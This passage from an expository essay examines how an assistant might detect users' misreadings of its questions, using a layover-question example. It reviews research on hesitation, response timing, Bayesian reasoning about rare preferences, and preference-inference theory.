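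The classifier detects non-understanding, because it relies on the user realising that something is wrong and saying so. Its test score (a macro F1 of 0.971) may also overstate how well it works. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to write many of the examples in which a user asks for clarification, but all 4,248 examples without such a request came from real users. Part of the score could therefore come from recognising machine-written text.

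The study's other signal was repetition. A program flagged any message that closely repeated the wording of an earlier one, even if other messages came between them. This doesn't depend on users knowing that they're confused. A traveller who misread the layover question and then typed "cheap flights to Lisbon" again would trigger it. But people repeat themselves for many reasons, and the repetition comes only after the assistant has acted on the wrong answer.

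In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) came closer to detecting a silent misreading, although their users misread charts rather than questions. The charts explained how an AI model had scored an application for a higher credit limit. One type used a curve to show how the applicant's score would change if a single factor, such as their rate of on-time payments, went up or down. In interviews, all nine participants tried to work out from these curves which factor had mattered most to the current score. One reasoned that it must be the factor with the steepest curve. The curves don't show which factor mattered most, but the participants rarely concluded that the information was missing.

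The researchers built a chatbot that looks for such mistakes in users' follow-up questions. Its description of each type of chart covers what the chart shows, how it works and what it can't show, including the wrong conclusions that people drew in the interviews. If someone looking at the curves asks which factor matters most, a language model compares the question with this description and finds that the chart can't show this. The chatbot explains why, then shows a chart that can. For a question it asks often, an assistant could use a similar list of misreadings collected from real users. This would help with misreadings that a model can't generate by itself.

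In an online study, 316 people saw either the curves or a chart of how much each factor had contributed to the score. They later answered questions without the chatbot, and for some of these the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had seen only the contribution chart recognised 28.7% of such questions, while those who had also used the full chatbot recognised 65.7%. Among people shown the curves, the figures were 16.4% and 60.6%. With a version of the chatbot that explained the chart's limits but didn't offer another chart, people recognised 49.7% for the contribution chart and 34.3% for the curves.

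These results show that the chatbot helped people understand the charts, but not how accurately it detected misreadings. A question that a chart can't answer may come from someone who has misread it, or from someone who understands it and wants to know something else. Users of the two chatbot versions had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, and 77.5% of all their questions went beyond what the chart could show, some probably out of curiosity.

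### How much different answers reveal

McRoy and Hirst give an example in which A asks, "Do you have a quarter?", intending to offer B one. If B says only "No", the conversation continues normally and the misunderstanding stays hidden. If B says, "I never lend money," A can tell that B took the question for a request and can correct the mistake.

The same holds for the layover question. The formats below run from the most revealing to the least.

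| Format | Example answer to "Do you mind a layover?" | What the assistant can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with a reason | "Yes, I worry about missing the connection" | The user understood the question and objects to a stop |
| Free text with a detail | "Yes, up to three hours" | The user probably thought the question was whether a stop is all right |
| A full statement | "A layover is fine" | The user accepts a stop, however they read the question |
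| A descriptive option | A click on "Nonstop flights only" | The user wants no stops, if they read the label |
| A bare answer | "Yes", typed or clicked | Almost nothing about how the user read the question |

The order is only approximate. "Gatwick" is a single word, but it clearly shows that the user confused "when" with "where". A reason can also fit both readings. A parent who says "Yes, I'm travelling with small children" might dread changing planes or might want a break halfway. Descriptive options prevent the mistake about "mind" because each label states the preference in full. But they don't reveal other mistakes. A user who thinks every layover lasts all night will click "Nonstop flights only", just like anyone else who prefers to fly direct.

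Survey researchers have long had the same problem with closed questions, which offer a fixed set of answers. *Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions* warns that respondents can misunderstand these questions without giving any sign of it. *Methodological Report 51* describes one remedy, the random probe, developed by the sociologist Howard Schuman. Interviewers ask a random part of the sample to explain the answers they chose. In *Random Probes of GSS Questions*, Smith (1989) used these explanations to examine about 30 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey. He found few problems overall, though people understood some questions in different ways. This encouraging result for carefully prepared survey questions may not apply to an assistant's questions, which it often writes moments before the user sees them.

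An assistant that made users explain every choice might get worse answers than one that offered clear options. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) notes that open questions take more time and effort, which can lead people to skip them or type gibberish.

### Why the layover "Yes" gets through

McRoy and Hirst's procedure would accept the "Yes" from the traveller who misread the question at the first step, because it's an expected reply to a yes-or-no question. Searching for other readings wouldn't help, because "Is a layover all right?" is also a yes-or-no question and the same replies fit both readings.

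The comparison of readings fares no better. Suppose that half of all travellers mind layovers. Among those who read the question correctly, half will answer "Yes" because they object to a stop. Among those who read it as "Is a layover all right?", half will also answer "Yes", because they don't object. The ratio is then

L = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1,

and the answer gives no evidence either way. If fewer travellers mind layovers, the ratio rises above 1, but only because of what the assistant assumes about travellers in general. It would be equally high for everyone who said "Yes", including those who had understood the question perfectly and really did object.

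## Finding the misreading in how the answer is given

The way a traveller says "Yes" to the layover question might show how they understood it, which the word alone doesn't. A traveller who waits four seconds and says "Um, yes?" may have noticed something odd about the question. One who answers before the assistant has finished speaking can't have heard the whole question.

*Modeling Speech Disfluency to Predict Conceptual Misalignment in Speech Survey Interfaces* (Ehlen, Schober and Conrad, 2005) gives the hypothetical example of a corporate lawyer who is cooking when an interviewer phones and asks how many hours a week the lawyer usually works. The lawyer's paid time includes lunches and golf, so the answer depends on what counts as work. The lawyer guesses, "Well… uh… usually seventy." Ehlen and colleagues interpret the hesitation as a hint that the lawyer's idea of work may differ from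 the interviewer's.

People can give this hint only if they have some doubt about the question, so hesitation should reveal non-understanding, or a misreading the user half suspects, more easily than a confident misreading like the one in the layover example.

### Hesitation in interviews

In 2004, Schober and Bloom looked for such hints in 42 telephone interviews where the researchers knew the right answers. Participants used documents such as receipts to answer survey questions about fictional people. One question asked whether someone had bought household furniture. The answer is clearly yes if the receipt is for an end table, but for a floor lamp it depends on the definition of furniture. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't count lamps.

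Conrad and Schober (2005) report in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* that people paused longer before answering the hard cases, said "um" or "uh" more often and restarted more of their sentences. They were also more likely to describe the purchase ("I bought a floor lamp") instead of answering yes or no.

Schober and Bloom compared hard cases with easy ones, not wrong answers with right ones, and someone can hesitate over the floor lamp and still answer correctly. People also tended to show more of these signs when the interviewer could explain the question, perhaps because they sensed that hesitating might get them help. They may do this less with an assistant, since Corti and Gillespie found that people tried less often to clear up misunderstandings when they knew they were talking to a machine.

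Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2012), in *Disfluencies and Gaze Aversion in Unreliable Responses to Survey Questions*, interviewed 42 people about their own lives, half by phone and half face to face. The researchers had no records to check the answers against, so participants later answered the same questions on paper, with definitions added. Where the interviewer hadn't explained the question, participants changed 32.1% of the answers they had given with an "um", a pause or a restart, compared with 21.9% of their fluent answers.

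The difference is too small to be of much use by itself. People hesitated in 57% of exchanges by phone and 42% face to face. If about half of all answers are hesitant, then about 27% of all answers changed, and the ratio from the previous section is

L = p(hesitation | changed) / p(hesitation | unchanged) ≈ (0.321 / 0.27) / (0.679 / 0.73) ≈ 1.3,

which is only slightly above 1. An assistant that checked every hesitant answer would check about half of its questions, and in about two-thirds of those checks the user would keep the same answer.

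People also hesitate for reasons other than trouble understanding the question. Participants said "um" or "uh" 19.1 times per 100 words when asked how many methods courses they had taken, but only 5.7 times for simple questions such as whether they studied full time. The first question requires people to remember and count, so they may hesitate even if they understand it.

A video assistant could also track where the user looks. In the face-to-face interviews, participants who looked away while answering were more likely to change their answer during the same exchange (24.7% against 4.3%). But looking away didn't predict whether they would change it after reading the definitions. Looking away can also be a sign of social discomfort. Kendrick and Holler (2017) recorded people's eye movements in conversation and found that they mostly looked at the questioner when giving the preferred answer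 to a yes-or-no question, such as accepting an offer, and mostly looked away when giving the other answer.

### Answers that come too fast or too slow

Ehlen and colleagues tested whether an automated interviewer could use these signs to decide when to explain a question. They asked 100 native English speakers, half under 40 and half over 65, to phone what the participants believed was a computer. An experimenter in the next room controlled its replies, which a synthetic voice read aloud. Each participant answered 12 government survey questions about fictional people, and half of the cases were hard.

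In the first phase, some participants got no explanations and others got them only on request. The researchers measured response latency, the time from the end of the question to the start of the answer. They also counted fillers such as "um", hedges such as "well", restarts, repetitions, self-corrections, mutterings and descriptions given instead of an answer. Another sign was repeating a word from the question. Someone who answers "Usually, fifty" instead of "Fifty" may be signalling that "usually" is open to interpretation.

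The researchers then used regression to find which signs predicted a wrong answer. Only latency was a significant predictor. Contrary to their expectations, slow answers were no more likely to be wrong overall, because people who answered hard questions very quickly were often wrong too. The best answers came in a middle range, which the researchers call the Goldilocks range. It ran from 2 to 7.2 seconds for all participants together.

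Conrad and Schober interpret a very fast answer as a sign of overconfidence and a very slow one as a sign of confusion. The lower limit on response time is therefore more interesting for detecting misreadings, since it might catch people who have no doubts.

Ehlen and colleagues also calculated separate ranges by age. Younger people did best when they took between 4.6 and 10.2 seconds, and older people when they took between 2.6 and 4.35 seconds.

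In the second phase, new participants heard an explanation whenever their latency fell outside the range. The voice read the official definition and repeated the question, and participants could then change their answer. The table includes the groups from the first phase, one of which heard an explanation after every question.

| When participants got an explanation | Correct answers on hard cases | Seconds per question (younger) | Seconds per question (older) |
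|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 16.1 | 19.2 |
| On request | 28% | 15.0 | 20.2 |
| On request, or outside the general range | 64% | 39.4 | 42.5 |
| On request, or outside the range for their age | 72% | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Always | 77% | 60.9 | 66.1 |

Participants answered about 94% of the easy cases correctly, with little difference between the groups. The differences between 64%, 72% and 77% were not statistically significant. Participants with the age-based ranges were therefore about as accurate as those who always got an explanation, and they spent 11 to 15 fewer seconds on each question.

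These hard cases tested only misreadings of what a word covers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who miss a negative, or take a request for permission as a request for an opinion, also answer unusually fast or slowly.

### How much of the gain came from detection

The general range was a poor predictor of wrong answers, even though the rise from 28% to 64% looks like successful detection. The regression that used the general range had an adjusted R² of 0.003, so it explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. The adjusted R² was 0.212 with the age-based ranges, but the researchers had chosen those ranges to maximize it, using answers from only 40 people.

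An explanation can help people even if the system chooses the moment at random. To measure the value of the timing, the experiment would have needed a group that got explanations at random and equally often. It had no such group, but the times in the table allow a rough estimate of how one would have done. Explaining every question added about 46 seconds per question, and the general range added about 23, so it probably led to an explanation for about half of the questions. Random explanations at that rate would have produced an accuracy on hard cases of about

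20% + 0.5 × (77% − 20%) ≈ 49%.

Participants actually reached 64%, so the timing may have helped direct explanations to the people who needed them. But explaining questions at random could have produced about two-thirds of the gain over no explanations. The age-based ranges led to explanations for roughly 72% of questions. Random explanations at that rate would have given a result of about 61%, and the actual result was also 72%.

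The false alarm rate also matters. Among the answers the researchers set aside for testing, the general range flagged 53.3% of the wrong answers and the age-based ranges flagged 83.3%. Ehlen and colleagues don't report how many correct answers each flagged. But if the general range flagged about half of all answers, it must have flagged nearly half of the correct ones too, so it did little better than chance. By the same reasoning, the age-based ranges flagged nearly two-thirds of the correct answers.

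These estimates are rough. Participants could also ask for explanations, and the calculation assumes that each explanation took about the same time.

A typed version of the experiment allows a more direct comparison. In *Bringing Features of Human Dialogue to Web Surveys*, Conrad, Schober and Coiner (2007) had 114 people answer similar questions on a computer. In two groups, a definition appeared if the participant did nothing for a certain time. The researchers recorded how often participants saw a definition on the hard cases, whether or not they had asked for it. The last column is a new estimate of how accurate participants would have been if the same share of definitions had appeared at random.

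| When participants saw a definition | Share of hard cases with a definition | Correct answers on hard cases | Estimate for random definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 24% | 24% |
| On request | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| On request, or after a general time limit | 75% | 48% | 59% |
| On request, or after a time limit for their age | 81% | 58% | 61% |
| Always | 100% | 70% | 70% |

Neither time limit probably did better than giving definitions at random would have. The table leaves out the easy cases, where the time limits might still have spared people unnecessary definitions.

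The poor result is probably partly because the limits only caught slow answers. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the computer offered help to people who took too long, but only 8 of the 22 participants who could have received this help did. Many of the others had already asked for a definition or answered, sometimes wrongly, before the offer appeared. Conrad and colleagues suggest also checking for very fast answers.

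People didn't seem to welcome the unrequested definitions. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants who could click for a definition rated the experience 3.40 on average. When the computer also gave unrequested definitions, the averages were 2.89 with the general limit and 2.50 with the age-based limit.

*The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) also suggests that human interviewers can make up for detecting fewer misunderstandings by explaining more. The study analysed telephone interviews with 490 people. Interviewers who were worse at reading nonverbal signs more often gave definitions before the other person could speak. This made no difference to the quality of the answers, though it may have taken more of everyone's time.

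### Cursor movements and typed answers

On a computer, cursor movement can reveal more than response latency does. Leipold, Kieslich and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Respondent Burden in Online Surveys*, wrote survey questions in several versions. They made the text longer, the wording more complex or the answer options harder to tell apart, and tested every combination. They measured how long people took, how often the cursor paused and how often it switched between moving up and down.

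Each of the three changes affected more than one of these measures. But complex wording affected the pauses more than similar options did, and similar options affected the changes of direction more. A system might therefore be able to tell whether a user is struggling to understand the question or to choose an answer. If the user understands the question but can't decide, rewording it won't help.

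Leipold and colleagues also describe a laboratory study by Horwitz and others in which cursor movements predicted how difficult people said a question was. But someone who confidently misreads a question doesn't find it difficult, so the traveller who skims the layover question may move the cursor straight to "Yes".

Response times are harder to interpret because long questions take longer to read and people get distracted. Fast answers to short questions can be ambiguous too, since a user who skims "Do you mind a layover?" may answer only slightly faster than one who reads it carefully. A two-second answer to a long question with four detailed options would be much better evidence of skimming.

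Most of these signs are missing from an ordinary text chat. The assistant can't hear an "um" or a rising tone, and users can delete a hesitant first attempt before sending "Yes". A slow reply may only mean that the user stepped away. Even if the app records response times, deleted text and changes of option, the model receives this information only if the developer passes it on. Claude's question tool, for example, doesn't normally return how long the user took.

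### Voice assistants

A voice assistant can record a user's hesitation, but its software may remove the signs of it before the language model receives the text. *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam, 2026) tests how this removal affects programs that classify what speakers are doing in a conversation. One category in its meeting transcripts covers the words people use to hold their turn before they answer. A simple classifier found 31.3% of these in the full transcripts but only 10.4% after the researchers removed fillers and short listening noises such as "mm".

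The effect depends on the setting and on which words the software removes. In call-centre conversations, removing only "um", "uh" and "erm" made little difference.

Recent work on voice systems often treats hesitation as a question of when the system should speak. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), which covers systems that can listen and talk at the same time, recommends waiting for the rest when a user says "I want to..." and falls silent. *Instruct-FD* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, includes users who think aloud or pause mid-sentence. It also includes users who interrupt with "wait, what?", but those users already know they're confused.

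Some systems try to detect hesitation. *ArguScale* (2026) describes a tool for following several live conversations at once. The tool counts fillers, drawn-out sounds and pauses of at least one second within a sentence, but it reports hesitation only after the second such sign in a turn, because single signs are too common when people are just looking for a word. This should reduce false alarms, but it would miss a traveller who says only "Um, yes."

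Other researchers look for subtler signs. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) notes that people who are in doubt typically take longer to answer, speak more slowly and end on a rising tone. The *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (2025) includes fillers, pauses and self-corrections among its signs of ambivalence or hesitancy. But even a system that detects doubt perfectly may not identify what the doubt is about. A traveller torn between a cheap flight and an easy journey might hesitate over the layover question because they understood it.

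### Age, disability and second languages

The older participants in Ehlen and colleagues' experiment used more fillers, restarts and repetitions than the younger ones. In the typed experiment, older participants averaged 48.7 seconds per question, compared with 30.7 for younger ones. If an assistant applied the same limits to everyone, it would probably interrupt older users more often.

Separate limits for each age group don't clearly solve this. In the telephone experiment, the best range for older people ended before the range for younger people began, so an answer after four seconds would count as normal from a 70-year-old but too fast from a 30-year-old. The age-based ranges seemed to help the older group, whose accuracy on hard cases was 75% with them and 57% with the general range. The younger group did about equally well with either. In the typed experiment, age-based ranges helped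 only the younger participants. Each of these groups had just ten people, so the limits may not work for anyone else.

Disabilities can affect the same signals. Someone who stutters may repeat or restart words whether or not they understand the question. A blind user may need to hear a screen reader go through all the options before choosing one, and someone with limited hand movement may take longer to reach a button. An assistant that treated these behaviors as signs of misunderstanding would keep explaining questions the user already understood.

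Ehlen and colleagues tested only native English speakers, so their ranges may not work for people using a second language. These users may answer slowly even when they have read the question carefully, because they may need extra time to translate it or find the right words. A familiar word may also mislead them into answering quickly, if recognising only part of the question makes them overconfident, like the Italians listening to Spanish in Ren and colleagues' study.

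Ehlen and colleagues and Conrad and colleagues both suggest comparing users with their own usual behaviour instead. If someone who normally answers within two seconds takes ten over the layover question, the delay is more informative than it would be from a stranger. The assistant would need several of the user's earlier answers to similar questions, preferably given to the same assistant. *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025) notes that people change how they communicate to suit the voice assistant they're using, so recordings of their conversations with other people may be a poor guide to how they normally talk to it.

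## Telling a misreading from an unusual preference

Suppose a traveller who has always booked the cheapest flight answers "Yes" to "Do you mind a layover?" They may have read the question as "Is a layover all right?", or they may have missed a connection last month and never want to change planes again. If they typed the answer at a normal speed and added nothing, neither its wording nor its timing makes one explanation more likely than the other.

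The assistant needs to know how often people misread the question and how often people like this traveller really mind layovers. Examining the answer more closely won't reveal either.

### How probable a misreading is

Bayes' rule combines these two numbers. Let m be the share of users who misread the question, and q the share of similar users who mind layovers. Assume that a misreading always reverses the answer, and that people who mind layovers misread the question as often as people who don't. A "Yes" then comes either from someone who doesn't mind and misread the question, or from someone who minds and read it correctly. The probability of a misreading is

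p(misread | "Yes") = m(1 − q) / [m(1 − q) + (1 − m)q].

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of users misread the question. If 30% of similar users mind layovers, then 7% of all users say "Yes" because they misread the question and 27% say it because they mind. The probability that a "Yes" comes from a misreading is 0.07 / 0.34, or about 21%. If only 10% mind layovers, each group makes up 9% of users, and the probability is 50%.

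| Share of similar users who mind layovers | Chance that a "Yes" is a misreading | Chance that a "No" is a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 21% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% |

When half of users mind layovers, the probability of a misreading stays at the original 10%. As the preference becomes rarer, a "Yes" is more likely to be a misreading and a "No" is less likely to be one. Once fewer people hold the preference than misread the question, most "Yes" answers are misreadings. If one user in fifty minded layovers, the probability that a "Yes" was a misreading would be 84%.

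The assumption that a misreading reverses the answer holds when a user misses a negative, but not for every mistake. Someone who thinks every layover lasts all night may say "Yes" when they would happily accept a one-hour stop in Madrid. The same mistake wouldn't make someone who dislikes short stops say "No", so a "No" would give the assistant no reason to suspect it.

### What later behaviour adds

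Suppose the assistant lists the nonstop flights first and the others below them, and the traveller opens a one-stop flight. Perhaps 60% of people who don't mind layovers would do this, and 15% of people who do mind would too, perhaps because of the price. The click is four times as likely if the "Yes" was a misreading, so the odds of a misreading increase fourfold. In the group where 30% mind layovers, the odds rise from 7:27 to 28:27, and the probability from 21% to 51%. In the group where 10% mind, the probability rises from 50% to 80%. If the traveller instead looks through the list and opens only nonstop flights, the probabilities fall to 11% and 32% respectively.

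How strongly the click suggests a misreading depends on the price difference. Plenty of people who hate layovers would look at a one-stop flight that saves them $400. Opening one that saves only $10 is much better evidence of a misreading, because few of them would bother for so little.

The assistant can get this evidence only if it leaves the one-stop flights in the list after the user says "Yes". If it removes them immediately, the user can't open them, and the assistant loses its best chance of finding out that it was wrong.

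### Who gets questioned

An assistant that knows users' booking histories could reasonably accept an answer from one user and doubt the same answer from another. Suppose that 90% of people with a certain history mind layovers. A "Yes" from one of them has about a 1% chance of being a misreading, compared with 50% for a user from the group where only 10% mind.

This puts most of the burden on people with rare preferences. Suppose the assistant questions everyone who says "Yes" among 1,000 users from the group where 10% mind layovers. Of the 100 people who mind, 90 read the question correctly and say "Yes", so the assistant questions them. Of the 900 who don't mind, it questions only the 90 who misread. It therefore questions 90% of the people with the rare preference and 10% of everyone else, and all of its false alarms fall on people with the rare preference. The remaining ten people who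 mind layovers misread the question and said "No". Because most people who don't mind layovers also say "No", the assistant doesn't question these ten and may book them a flight with a layover.

Asking a user to confirm an answer is a minor nuisance, but silently correcting it is worse, especially when the assistant's estimate of q is wrong. Suppose the assistant believes that 5% of a group mind layovers, when the true share is 30%. It calculates a 68% chance that a "Yes" is a misreading, so it treats the user as someone who doesn't mind. Among 1,000 users in the group, it corrects 70 misreadings and overrides 270 people who meant what they said. If it then saves the corrected answers as preferences, it will have no record of anyone in the group minding layovers, and it will judge the next "Yes" even more likely to be a misreading.

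This assistant also had no reason to ask the question, since it treats "Yes" and "No" the same way. An answer that seems improbable may justify asking again, depending on how bad each kind of mistake would be, but it's a poor reason to assume the user meant the opposite.

Past bookings can also mislead the assistant about what someone wants. A traveller who has booked ten one-stop flights may dislike stops but have no nonstop flights from their local airport to the places they visit. A booking reveals a preference only if the traveller could have chosen something else.

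### When the machine is wrong about the options

Researchers who study how machines learn preferences have a formal model of this problem. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat almost anything a person does in front of a robot as a choice from a set of options. For example, someone who switches the robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that they prefer it to stop. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this framework to model demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

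The framework has two main parts. The choice set C contains the options the person could have picked, and the grounding function ψ links each option to what the robot would then do. If r measures how much the person values an outcome, the probability that they choose option c is

p(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum covers every option c′ in C. People usually choose what they value most, and a higher β means that they do so more reliably. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the choice to r.

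The choice set for the layover question is "Yes" and "No". The assistant links "Yes" to a list of nonstop flights and "No" to a list of all flights. A user who misses the negative in the question considers the same two options but links them to the opposite lists. The assistant therefore has the right choice set but the wrong grounding function, and it learns the reverse of what the user wants.

The formula allows for slips, which become rarer as preferences get stronger, but not for misreadings. With β = 1, a person who values one list 1 point more than the other picks the wrong one 27% of the time. If the difference is 4 points, they do so only 2% of the time. But a user who has misread the question will confidently choose the wrong answer even if they feel strongly. An assistant that allows only for slips will take such an answer as strong evidence of a preference. It could avoid this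 by including a second grounding function for the misread question and weighting the two by how often people misread.

Jeon and colleagues also show how to combine several actions by multiplying their probabilities, much like the earlier calculation that combined the "Yes" with the click. This is valid only if the actions are independent once the person's preferences are known. Two clicks on cheap one-stop flights may both come from the same tight budget, so counting them separately would make the assistant too sure of a misreading.

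Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may be wrong about a choice set it can't observe. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines the effects of such errors. In its main example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, one of which costs more, contains fewer peanuts and has flashy packaging. The shopper notices only that pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

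Freedman and colleagues measured the damage by simulating a robot that watched a person choose a route across a grid containing lava. The robot tried to infer how much the person cared about avoiding lava and about the length of the route. The person and the robot had different sets of possible routes, with 24 cases for each kind of error. The researchers compared the robot's results with those of a robot that knew the person's real options. In the table, a negative loss means the mistaken robot did slightly better.

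| The robot's error about the options | Did the person consider the best route? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| It adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| It does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| It adds some | No | 0.228 |
| It does both | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors about the options did no harm. If the person considered the best route, leaving options out and adding them had exactly opposite effects. Freedman and colleagues prove that these errors cancel out on average when omissions and additions are equally common and the person would make the same choice either way. The errors probably won't balance this way for an assistant, because users seem more likely to overlook options on a screen than to imagine extra ones.

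The loss in the last row is about nine times as large as in any other. This loss can occur when a person picks the better of two bad options and the robot assumes they turned down several good ones. Suppose a traveller accepts a 5 a.m. flight because they believe the only alternative is to stay at home. The assistant assumes they also considered flights at ten and noon, so it infers that they like getting up early. In the simulations, the robot could infer that the person wanted to walk through as much lava as possible.

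Another simulation resembled a misread question. The simulated person took "goal" to mean the place where the route had to end, so they considered only routes that ended there. The robot treated the goal as one feature of the grid among others. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person never considered it and chose a long route through lava instead. This interpretation led the robot to badly wrong conclusions and a loss of 0.666.

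A robot can easily detect the problem when someone makes a choice it assumed was impossible, such as answering "Gatwick" to "When do you want to fly?" Freedman and colleagues say the robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour. For other cases, they suggest assuming that people had many options, since this makes the error in the last row less likely. But this advice would not have helped the robot in the peanut example, which assumed too many options.

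Other wrong assumptions about people can be just as damaging. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which errors the standard models of human behaviour can tolerate, and find that even a slightly wrong assumption about the outcomes of actions can produce very large errors in the inferred preferences. If a user clicks "approve and remember" thinking that it covers a single file, and the assistant assumes they knew what the button did, it will greatly overestimate how much freedom they wanted to give it.

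The same issue arises when companies train language models on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) found that people's preferences depended on how capable they thought the AI was, and that simple interventions could change these beliefs. Two people with the same values might therefore give different answers because they disagree about what the AI can do.

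### What more data can and cannot fix

Suppose 34% of users answer "Yes" to the layover question. This is what the assistant would see if 10% misread the question and 30% mind layovers. But it would see the same if 30% misread it and 10% mind:

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34.

In the first case, 21% of the "Yes" answers are misreadings, and in the second, 79% are. No number of additional answers would show which case is true, because they would only confirm the 34%. The assistant needs other information about its users to estimate how often people misread a question.

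Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this result. They describe a person by their preferences R and a planner p, which turns preferences into behaviour and includes all of the person's mistakes. The behaviour is p(R). Now define an opposite planner −p, which treats any preferences the way p would treat their reverse. A person with the opposite planner and the opposite preferences behaves in exactly the same way:

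(−p)(−R) = p(R).

In the layover example, the pair is someone who minds layovers and read the question correctly, and someone who doesn't mind them and read it backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one, so choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, won't reliably identify the true one. They conclude that a machine needs assumptions about people that it can't get from watching them. Assuming that most people understand the question would rule out a complete reversal, but it wouldn't settle the 34% example, because most people understand the question in both cases.

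A longer record of one user's behaviour may not help either. In *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. The user has a fixed tendency to misperceive them, taking a good result as good with probability u and a bad result as good with probability v. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, the user sees it succeed with probability

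ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

A user who perceives everything correctly, but whose options really succeed with probability ν, would make each choice with the same probability as one who misreads the question. An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't tell the two users apart, however long the record is. When Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers on records of up to 800 choices, the accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

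As in the layover problem, someone who consistently misreads a certain kind of question may leave the same record as someone with different tastes. Similarly, if a user misperceives 10% of results and an option succeeds 30% of the time, they see it succeed 34% of the time.

Economists have the same difficulty telling inattention from preference. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, attention alone could explain any pattern of choices. If 34% of travellers pick a nonstop flight, perhaps 34% noticed only that flight. In the paper's simulations, adding assumptions about how attention works ruled out many wrong preference orders and recovered much of the true one, even with limited data.

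A machine can sometimes recover from a misunderstanding if it has an accurate model of what the person believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of someone who scores pieces of code without noticing that one has a security flaw. If none of the other pieces has a flaw the person can see, the scores contain no information about how the person feels about security flaws. A machine could even infer that the person likes them.

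The person might then score a second piece of code that is the same in every way that matters, but notice its flaw this time. Say they gave the first piece 1 and give this one −4. If the machine correctly models them as having missed the first flaw, it can subtract the scores and infer that a flaw is worth −5 to them. If it wrongly models them as having seen both flaws, it has two equivalent pieces of code with very different scores. In a model without random errors, this contradiction would at least show that something is wrong. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the machine can recover the person's values if it has a correct model of how they perceived each item and if those perceptions together cover everything that matters to them.

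An assistant rarely knows how a user read its question. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent what people believe, but they haven't tested this. A second question about layovers would still help if the user is unlikely to misread it in the same way, because the two answers might then conflict.

The machine can also change the situation and observe how the person responds. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that behaviour alone doesn't reveal both what people want and what they believe, but experiments in different environments potentially can. Biechy and colleagues simulate one such experiment, in which the observer repeatedly makes a user's chosen option fail. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts results that contradict their expectations, keeps choosing it. After 16 forced failures,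 the observer could distinguish the two types well.

Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures would be far too disruptive for real users and say systems should never fabricate outcomes. The test can also fail completely for a fixed bias that doesn't depend on the user's expectations, the kind most like a habit of misreading. An experiment helps only if the competing explanations predict different behaviour. Asking "Do you mind a layover?" again might produce the same misreading, but "Should I include flights with a stop?" should get a "Yes" from a traveller who misread the first question and a "No" from one who does mind layovers.

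*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about personal archives. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive but call for different actions, any method that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A direct and reliable statement of the person's preference would solve the problem. For an assistant, the hard part is knowing whether a statement is reliable, since the traveller's mistaken "Yes" was also direct.

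Telling people what a question is about may prevent some of these errors. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a simulated robot arm to carry coffee by choosing between pairs of movements. In some rounds, the robot first named the feature it was unsure about, such as its distance from a laptop, and asked people to focus on that. In those rounds, it learned the intended behaviour significantly better from the same number of answers, and people found the questions easier.

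The robot's model gives each feature a weight for how much attention the person pays to it, and features they ignore get a weight of zero. But Merker and colleagues set these weights by what the robot asked people to focus on, without measuring what the people actually considered. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all. If a user misunderstands or ignores the instruction, the robot will again misinterpret their choice.

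Sometimes the reason for a choice doesn't matter. In *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) prove that an economist can calculate the distribution of gains and losses from a price change without knowing whether shoppers disliked a product or never noticed it. The result holds if the economist knows how demand responds to prices and the price change doesn't affect which products people consider. Similarly, a travel assistant may not need to find out what the traveller meant by "Yes". If the cheapest and fastest flight to Lisbon is nonstop, the traveller will probably want it whether or not they mind layovers.

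## Finding misread questions across many users

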